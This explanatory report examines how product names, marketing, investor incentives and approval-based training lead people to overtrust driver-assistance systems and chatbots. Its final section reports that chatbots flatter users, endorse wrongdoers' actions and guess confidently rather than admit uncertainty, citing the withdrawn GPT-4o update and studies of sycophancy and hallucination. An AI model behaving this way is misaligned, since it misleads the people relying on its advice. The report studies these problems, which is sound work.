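After an hour of driving, the two groups' beliefs were closer together, and they differed significantly on only three of the eight possible collisions. This was mainly because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. Before driving, 27% of them wrongly thought that the system would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards 62% did.

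The drive had gone well and had given them almost no chance to see the system fail. An earlier experiment that Singer and Jenness summarise had a different result. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, overstated or understated descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The participants then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks, and their beliefs about it moved closer to the truth. Those who had read the overstated description lost trust in the system and ended up trusting it least.

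Experience therefore seems to correct an exaggeration if users encounter the system's limits, and to reinforce it otherwise. In a 2015 follow-up by Beggiato and colleagues, fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control on the same real route ten times over two months. They tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road. Most owners of driver-assistance systems are in much the same position, because they rarely encounter the dangerous failures.

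### Why the boldest name doesn't have the most confident owners

IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, roughly 200 per system. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

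Autopilot users were not the most confident, which suggests that the name was not the main influence. The 41-point difference between owners of the other two systems, Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist, is even harder to attribute to names, because members of the public in Teoh's survey made fairly similar judgements about those two names.

The design of Super Cruise may explain its users' answers. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the versions of Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist in the survey required hands on the wheel almost all the time. Someone who has driven hands-free for months may well feel that the car is driving itself, whatever the system is called, and some Super Cruise users may have meant only this. More worryingly, Super Cruise users were also the most likely of the three groups to say that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving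 became safe with the system on.

Cadillac's television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. They accurately showed that drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but probably did little to remind viewers that drivers still had to watch the road. The owners of each system also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were men and most were over 50, Autopilot owners were mostly men and tended to be younger, and ProPILOT owners were more evenly mixed. People who want a car that drives itself may also seek out a hands-free system, so some of their confidence may have come before the purchase.

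IIHS concluded that design and marketing had probably both contributed, and that demographics may have too. Researchers can't measure how much each factor mattered by surveying owners. They would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by lending people identical cars with hands-free steering enabled in only half of them.

The UK survey comes closest to isolating the effect of a name, because "Full Self-Driving" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" differ by a single word. Adding "(Supervised)" cut the share of people who thought the system needed no attention from 12% to 4%. The share who thought drivers could take their hands off the wheel fell from 32% to 22%, and the share who thought they could use a hand-held phone fell from 18% to 12%. But most of the people who changed their answer about attention went from "no attention" to "some attention", and the total share who were wrong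 stayed at 44%. All respondents were asked about both names, so they may have noticed the extra word more than they would in a showroom.

### Whether warnings correct the impression

Sellers can reply that this matters little because customers get much more information than the name. The manual explains the system's limits, the car displays warnings, and owners soon learn that they have to pay attention.

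Nearly everyone in the AAA Foundation experiment knew the basic rule after a short training session, and in the UK survey 81% knew that a driver can't sleep or drink alcohol with Autopilot on. But people can know the rule without knowing why it matters. Singer and Jenness told both groups that the car detected and responded only to vehicles in front of it. After driving, 84% of the DriveAssist group still knew that it wouldn't respond to vehicles at its sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. The more enthusiastic presentation given to the AutonoDrive group seems to have obscured this information.

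Owners don't appear to be especially well informed either. AAA (2019), the American motoring association, found that many owners of cars with driver-assistance technology misunderstood what it could do, and that few had looked for information about it. Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021) reported that researchers at MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power gave 4,000 car owners a multiple-choice quiz in 2021. Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don’t Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reported that only 37% of them, and 32% of the Tesla owners, understood what an autonomous car can and can't do. People who claimed to know a great deal about such cars did worse.

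Moss and colleagues found the same pattern four years later. In their survey, 62% of people who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars were wrong about how much attention Autopilot needs, compared with 20% of people who had never heard of such cars. Of those who had driven with at least one driver-assistance feature, 50% were wrong, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Some of the difference is because less experienced people more often said they didn't know. The experienced drivers were also younger and more often male, and younger people and men made more mistakes in general. Even so, the figures are evidence against relying on owners to know the limits.

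Owner's manuals may not help much with the details. *Consumer Driving Automation System Education* found that people who had studied an owner's manual or videos were less sure about alerts and appropriate use than about what the technologies were for. IIHS president David Harkey said in 2019 that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, but that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody".

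Warnings work better when they appear at the right moment and agree with the system's name. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested two sets of dashboard displays on 37 employees of Germany's federal highway research institute in 2023. One set used names similar to those in current marketing, such as "Pilot Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot". The other used descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode hands-off" and "Automated Mode", and most of its systems showed a short reminder of the driver's role when they came on.

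People who saw the descriptive set answered 73% of the questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% for the others. The benefit was particularly large for the hands-free Level 2 system. But they did not do significantly better on questions about which activities they were allowed to perform, scoring 53% compared with 44%. The study was small and took place at a computer. It also changed the names and reminders together, and more than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had relied on them.

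Drivers may also see a warning and ignore it. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* cites studies in which Autopilot users drove hands-free for long periods and ignored prompts to retake the wheel. Autopilot and Super Cruise can lock out a driver who keeps doing this, and around 40% of their users in the IIHS survey said the system had switched off and would not restart. Some of them had confused a brief suspension with a lockout, so the true lockout rate is lower. Most users who had received attention reminders said the reminders were helpful and made them feel safer, which suggests that carmakers could use more reminders without losing customers.

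### From beliefs to behaviour and crashes

Most of these studies measured what people said. Few of Teoh's respondents had a car with a Level 2 system, and someone who tells an interviewer that they could safely let go of the wheel may still hold it on a real motorway. Other people know the rule and break it.

The most direct evidence that a description can affect safety is a 2018 German simulator experiment. Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave people introductory material designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 system. Those with raised trust spent more time looking at another task and were less likely to step in when the car's behaviour was questionable. When the system handed back control in a dangerous situation, they responded more slowly and crashed more often. But Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, so the result may not fully apply to Level 2.

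Evidence from the road is weaker. During the AAA Foundation experiment, Super Cruise switched off without advance notice at the edge of its mapped area. Of the AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the experiment (2020) lists this gap as a key finding, but Singer and Jenness had set their cutoff at four seconds, where the difference was not statistically significant. With only 76 drivers in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it could also have produced a gap like this by chance.

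Investigators of real crashes can't observe what the driver would have done if the system had been called something else. The US National Transportation Safety Board cited overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal Tesla crash. Separately, in 2017, board member Christopher Hart worried that drivers might conclude from the name that they needn't pay attention. The surveys support his concern, but it is still a conjecture about what drivers were thinking. Comparing crash rates before and after a company renamed a system would be more informative, provided that the software, warnings and drivers stayed much the same.

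### Describing an AI assistant

Descriptions also affect how people judge chatbots, although an impressive description can backfire. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people they would plan a trip with a bot modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler". The bot was actually a customer-support worker who typed replies without knowing which description the participant had seen, so the quality of the help was about the same in every group.

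One experiment measured 140 participants' opinions before and after they used the bot. Another asked 80 people who never used it how interested they were in trying it. The scores are averages on a five-point scale.

| | Described as highly competent | Described as less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying it, without using it | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
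| Usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to keep using it, after use | 3.42 | 4.25 |

People were more attracted to a product with an impressive description but more satisfied after using one described modestly. In a further experiment with 120 participants, the product described as a toddler again did best after use. Participants' intention to keep using it scored 4.42, compared with 3.35 for the one described as a trained professional. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast with expectations. They argue that people judge a product against what they expected, so they forgive a toddler's gaps in knowledge more readily than a professional's.

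A company could take this as a reason to advertise modestly, but it has to attract customers before it can satisfy them. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers might attract users with a competent persona, then lower their expectations once the conversation begins. That may well make users happier, but it is uncomfortably close to selling a car under a bold name and explaining its limits in the manual.

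Disappointment can protect users only if they notice what went wrong. The hidden workers had a fixed list of flights and hotels, and they said so when someone asked for information that wasn't in it. A chatbot that confidently invents the information gives no such signal. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) cites several studies in which people lost trust in an AI system, and sometimes stopped using it, once they realised it made mistakes or did worse than expected.

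Khadpe and colleagues did not measure whether people checked the bot's answers, so their results are more about appeal and satisfaction than overtrust. The experiments also predate ChatGPT and tested labels such as "toddler", which no company uses for a product. Comparable tests of current labels, such as "agent" and "copilot", are hard to find. The closest is in the UK survey, where 22% of people thought a driver could let go of the wheel while using a feature called "Co-pilot", compared with 35% for "Autopilot". The name "Co-pilot" may remind drivers that they still have to drive, but this doesn't show that it makes office workers check a spreadsheet.

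*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct. The label "agent" could therefore lead people to give a system too much authority, even if they have a fair idea of its accuracy. Asking them how much they trust the system might not reveal this. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that a worker may consider an agent highly accurate and still keep a task that is high-stakes or personally meaningful. An experiment on these labels would need to record which tasks people hand over and which results they check.

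## How subscriptions and investors reward claims of autonomy

Tesla's published figures on Full Self-Driving show how claims of autonomy earn a company money. Customers pay for the software, and investors buy Tesla's shares partly because they expect its cars to drive themselves one day. Investors' expectations are a much larger source of reward than customers' payments.

### Selling a capability before it exists

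Until February 2026, Tesla customers could buy Full Self-Driving with a single payment. The price peaked at $15,000, according to *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026). It was $8,000 when Tesla withdrew the option, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. Buyers got a driver-assistance system and the prospect of updates that would make it far more capable. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing described a system designed to complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

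Tesla now charges $99 a month for the supervised system. At that rate, the old prices of $8,000 and $15,000 would pay for about 81 and 152 months. The latter is more than 12 years, and few people keep a car that long, which suggests that part of the price was for future capabilities. The comparison is rough because the subscription price has changed over the years and a paid-up package may add to a car's resale value. But the software was also less capable when people paid those prices, which makes it more likely that they were paying for what it might become.

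When a company sells a future capability, its income depends on how likely buyers think that capability is to arrive. Suppose a buyer thinks a supervised system is worth $4,000 and an unsupervised one $20,000. If the buyer thinks there is a 25% chance that an update will remove the need for supervision, the system with the promised update is worth 4,000 + 0.25 × 16,000 = $8,000. At a 50% chance, it is worth $12,000. The seller can charge $4,000 more by making the promise more convincing, without improving the software.

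The buyer also carries most of the risk of delay. Tesla has yet to deliver unsupervised driving to the hundreds of thousands of owners who, according to Lambert, paid for it upfront. Some of them may need new hardware first. *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* (Stumpf) reports that Tesla plans to limit the unsupervised version to approved areas and to cars with its latest hardware. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that management skipped a question about upgrades for older cars on the October 2026 call, although shareholders had voted it into the top five.

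Accounting rules postpone part of the reward, because a company that is paid for something it hasn't yet supplied must record the money as deferred revenue until it delivers. Tesla's *Revenue Recognition* note gives a deferred balance of about $3.6 billion at the start of 2025. During the year, Tesla added $1,083 million and recognised $956 million as revenue. After other adjustments, the balance had grown to about $3.87 billion. The balance covers internet connectivity, free charging and software updates as well as Full Self-Driving, so it doesn't show how much Tesla owes for Full Self-Driving alone. Tesla can use the cash before it recognises the revenue.

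Selling autonomy in advance can also encourage overtrust. An owner who expects an update to make the car autonomous has to judge after each one whether it has, and may mistake a smoother drive for the feature they paid for.

### From one payment to a monthly fee

Tesla stopped offering the package for outright purchase on February 14, 2026. A month earlier, it had dropped Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, during a dispute with California's regulator over the name. New cars still come with cruise control that brakes and accelerates by itself, but drivers who want the car to stay centred in its lane must now pay the $99 a month, Tom's Guide reported.

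A monthly subscription is more honest in one respect because, as Electrek points out, it doesn't require Tesla to promise that the car will one day be autonomous. Customers pay for what the system does now and can cancel if it disappoints them.

Selling by subscription doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the price will rise as the system becomes more capable, so the company still gains if customers overestimate it. Tesla has also stopped including lane centring as standard, which steers people who want only modest help towards Full Self-Driving, the product whose name claims the most autonomy.

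Tesla gives buyers a free month of Full Self-Driving with each new car. The trial should help them judge comfort and convenience, but they can learn very little from it about rare errors. If the system made one dangerous error every 50,000 miles, about 98% of trial users would see none in a month of typical driving.

Tesla counted 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. This includes everyone who bought the package outright and still has an active car, but excludes free trials. BitcoinMiningStock's *Tesla, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* puts the share of upfront buyers at 70% at the end of 2025. By autumn 2026 it had fallen to about half, according to Stumpf. The number of each kind of customer and the income from monthly fees can be calculated from those shares and the American price.

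| | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active subscriptions, as Tesla counts them | 1.10 million | 1.74 million |
| Customers who paid upfront | About 770,000 | About 870,000 |
| Customers who pay monthly | About 330,000 | About 870,000 |
| Monthly fees, as an annual total | About $390 million | About $1.03 billion |

Tesla's definition inflates the number of subscribers, but it also hides how fast the subscription business is growing. The total rose by 58% in nine months, while the number of people paying monthly rose by more than 160%.

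Those fees bring in roughly $260 million a quarter. That is less than 1% of the $28.05 billion in third-quarter revenue that Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, but equivalent to more than a third of the quarter's $718 million operating profit. Serving another subscriber costs little, but developing the software is expensive, and Tesla doesn't publish a separate profit figure for Full Self-Driving, so the product may not have recovered its costs.

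Full Self-Driving may also help Tesla sell cars. On Tesla's July 2025 earnings call, Musk said even the supervised version was "a huge selling point" (MarketBeat transcript, 2025). Tesla says more than 75% of its new cars in North America came with a subscription in the third quarter of 2026, up from just over 55% in the second. Lambert notes that Tesla doesn't define this measure. Some buyers may have subscribed mainly to get lane centring, so the figure doesn't show how many were attracted by the prospect of a car that drives itself.

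### What investors pay for

A company's shares are worth what investors expect it to earn in future, adjusted for how uncertain and distant those earnings are. Suppose a carmaker's existing business is worth $50 billion, and a successful driverless-taxi business would add $1,000 billion. If investors give the taxi business a 10% chance of success, they will value the company at $50 billion + 0.10 × $1,000 billion = $150 billion. Raising that chance to 12% adds $20 billion, or 40% of the value of the existing business.

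An executive can also raise the share price by persuading investors that autonomy is coming sooner, even if their estimate of its eventual success doesn't change. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a business they expect in two years is worth a third more to them today than the same business in five.

Tesla's share price depends heavily on expectations of this kind. It closed at $386.47 on October 21, 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). The company had earned $0.91 a share over the previous four quarters, so investors were paying about 425 times its annual profit. At 20 times profit, the price would have been about $18.

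That ratio is somewhat inflated, because heavy research spending is reducing current profits. On Tesla's own adjusted measure of earnings, it is about 225. Investors are also betting on humanoid robots, energy storage and AI chips, so the share price doesn't show how much they would pay for autonomy alone. But Tesla clearly wants them to look beyond cars. Its revenue fell by 3% in 2025, and it told investors it was turning from a "hardware-centric business" into "a physical AI company", according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla energy storage deployments jumped in ‘crucial AI transformation year’*.

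With about 3.2 billion shares, Tesla was worth roughly $1.25 trillion at that price. A 1% rise would add about $12.5 billion, as much as 12 years of monthly Full Self-Driving fees at the current rate. The gain goes to shareholders, but the company also benefits because it can issue fewer shares to raise the same amount of money or pay employees. A claim that adds few subscriptions may still be very valuable if it changes what investors expect.

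Investors have some real progress to go on. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. Musk's forecasts have been far more ambitious. In July 2025 he said that, if regulators approved, the service would probably be available to half the US population by the end of that year. A year later, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed seven metropolitan areas, and the cars in one of them, the San Francisco Bay Area, still had safety drivers.

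### A pay award that counts subscriptions

Musk also has a personal incentive to increase subscriptions. One milestone in his 2025 pay award is 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions, according to Lambert, and Tesla's published subscription total uses the award's definition.

By that count, Tesla had reached 17% of the target in September 2026. It added 260,000 subscriptions in the third quarter, and at that pace it would need about eight more years to reach the target. If the total kept growing by 67% a year, Tesla would need about three and a half years.

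Tesla applies the award's definition to its supervised system, so Musk can get closer to this milestone without reducing the supervision the car needs. Better software would attract subscribers, but so would lower prices, approval in more countries, or advertising that makes the existing system sound more independent. The published count combines customers who understand the system's limits with those who overtrust it.

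Paying an executive for sales is ordinary, and the subscription target does not require exaggeration. A company could reduce the risk by also tying pay to how well customers understand their duties or how attentively they supervise the car. Driver-monitoring cameras could supply some of the evidence, but the company would need to stop managers from improving the scores by loosening the monitoring.

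### How claims made to investors reach drivers

Companies can't easily tell investors one thing and customers another, because earnings calls are public and journalists report the most striking forecasts, which reach owners and future buyers too.

At Tesla, talking to investors is especially hard to separate from advertising. Tesla (2025) states in its annual report that it has historically achieved sales "without relying on traditional advertising", and that it monitors its "public narrative". Free news coverage can replace some of the advertising that other carmakers pay for. A customer may therefore first hear what the car can supposedly do from coverage of an earnings call.

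Claims of autonomy often lose their qualifications as they are repeated. In its annual report, Tesla tells investors that drivers remain responsible for staying fully engaged, but in the same passage it describes every new Tesla as "designed for autonomy", which is what it hopes the car will become. In its quarterly update, Tesla leaves the warning about supervision to a footnote. Stumpf's article on the latest results includes the word "Supervised", but its subheading describes the product as "$99 per month autonomy software" without mentioning the driver's duty.

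Accurate news about robotaxis can still mislead Tesla owners. Tesla operates driverless taxis in a limited set of places, while its customers drive almost anywhere. An owner who hears that Teslas are carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel may reasonably wonder why they still have to supervise their own car.

Customers also spread claims of autonomy. In July 2026 Tesla began letting owners view and share statistics on how much they use Full Self-Driving, which it said would make the system "more social and interactive". A friend who sees that an owner used it for 95% of their miles can't tell how often the owner had to intervene. Researchers have not measured how much of drivers' trust comes from investor news, so its contribution to overreliance is a plausible inference.

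### When exaggeration costs more than it earns

A subscription business loses money if disappointed customers leave quickly enough. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average customer stays for 20 months and pays $1,980 at Tesla's price of $99 a month. If 10% cancel, those figures fall to 10 months and $990. An exaggeration that increased sign-ups by 50% but doubled the cancellation rate would therefore reduce revenue from each group of new customers by a quarter.

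Tesla doesn't yet publish its cancellation rate, although it told investors it would share more data in future. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether people keep paying because the product meets their expectations. Even a low rate would be weak evidence of safety, because most customers never experience a dangerous error.

Selling a promise can also leave a company with lasting obligations. Owners who paid upfront have a claim that monthly subscribers don't, and some have sued Tesla. Satisfying them costs more if older cars need new computers. A share price based on optimistic forecasts can also fall sharply if investors stop believing them.

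Other carmakers have chosen more modest names, such as Nissan's ProPilot Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, so companies can resist the incentive to exaggerate. A large carmaker with steady sales may have more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from a bolder name. Its investors may also value it mainly for the cars it already sells, in which case a claim about autonomy would raise its share price less.

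Tesla chose a more modest name in Europe when a bold one threatened its access to customers. It adopted the new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", to help win regulators' approval, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

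## How tuning for user approval makes AI systems sound too sure

A chatbot's answers can encourage overtrust, just as advertisements can. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together will probably never see the developer's test results, but will notice how certain the reply sounds. Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer replies that sound confident or agree with them.

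### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, often using human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

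Tuning for user approval can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost all the time. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of the method, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the confident answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is how strongly the developer ties the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that used to sound confident half the time would then do so about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the cautious answer in 40% of comparisons. With β at 0.5, it would sound confident only 69% of the time.

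Raters also tend to reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined data on people's preferences between answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer, one that flattered users or agreed with them more than the facts justified, over a correct one.

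Users who like the answers come back, and the developer can use their ratings in the next round of training, which can keep the cycle going. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering product. Human feedback can also make answers more truthful, because raters mark down the errors they notice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that human feedback has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. It offers much less protection against errors that raters can't spot.

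### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had started to excessively praise and agree with users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it before the full launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch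 process. It launched the new version because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

Outsiders can't check how much each change contributed, but OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company had little to gain by admitting that it had trained on user approval and then overruled its testers' doubts. The episode also shows that flattery can harm the company whose chatbot produces it. Users noticed the flattery because it was blatant, many of them mocked the chatbot publicly, and OpenAI reversed course within days.

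### What flattery does to people seeking advice

Less obvious flattery was already common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew, so withdrawing it didn't remove the problem.

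Cheng and colleagues took some of their test questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one case, which The Decoder quotes, someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

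Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 7, and the other measures are on scales from 1 to 7.

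| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
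| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people's stated willingness to return increased by 13%. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was more objective were influenced more. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to their judgement, so a developer probably couldn't fix the problem by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

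The experiments are less conclusive about how much people like flattery. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned for eight rounds, and a tactful chatbot that questioned the user's account might have lost far fewer people. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

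Cheng and colleagues also couldn't know who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, because they heard only one side of each. Participants who became more certain they were right may have been right. The imagined conflicts provide firmer evidence of harm, because the Reddit forum had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. When participants wrote to the other person in these conflicts, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

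### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Besides sycophantically taking a user's side, chatbots can sound too sure about plain facts. Kalai asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, some hallucinations are a predictable result of pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets capital cities wrong because they appear often in the text.

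Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

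"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) suggests stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with a probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by guessing, so it should abstain.

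| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty of 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty of 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Developers who care about leaderboard rankings therefore have a reason to reject improvements that make their models more honest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested one such improvement on four models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

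| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the four models, this simple check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, the figure developers often advertise, so a company that adopted the check would look worse on a standard leaderboard.

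User approval and test scores are separate pressures, and the experiment on scoring didn't involve any users. They are connected when companies use test results to sell a model. Both also favour a definite answer when the person judging it can't see, or doesn't count, the harm a wrong answer would do.

### Who has changed the scoring

Some organisations now penalise wrong answers when they test AI models. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a factual knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience, whose main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the benchmark among its measures of factuality. The previous year's edition had observed that hallucination benchmarks were struggling to catch on.

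Anthropic also uses this kind of scoring. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a "net score" that gives +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. This scoring encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. That is better than encouraging it to guess every time, but a 50% threshold would be reckless for questions about drug doses.

The penalty chosen for wrong answers can change which model looks best. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gives early AA-Omniscience results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results from autumn 2026 for newer models. The shares of wrong answers in this table, and the share of right answers for Gemini 4 Carbon, are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows what each model would have scored with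 a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Published score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | About 40% | 13 | About −67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | About 33% | 10 | About −56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | 54 | About 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | 46 | About 2 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 under the published scoring but would have lost with the higher penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave over four times as many wrong answers. Any of these models might have abstained more often if the question had stated a penalty of 3, so the last column shows only how the answers they actually gave would have scored.

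Changing one test has a limited effect if buyers look at a broader ranking. Artificial Analysis combines AA-Omniscience with other tests in its Intelligence Index. An earlier version of the index gave accuracy and hallucination rate equal weights of 6.25%. The current version gives accuracy 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

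The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. For a model that answers half the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, guessing on one more question would have raised its expected index score under the old weights only if the guess was more than 67% likely to be right. Under the new weights, that threshold is 50%, so the index still discourages wild guessing, but less than before.

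### What users think the model knows

Ordinary users can't see these probabilities. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability that models assigned to their answers with people's confidence in those answers. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

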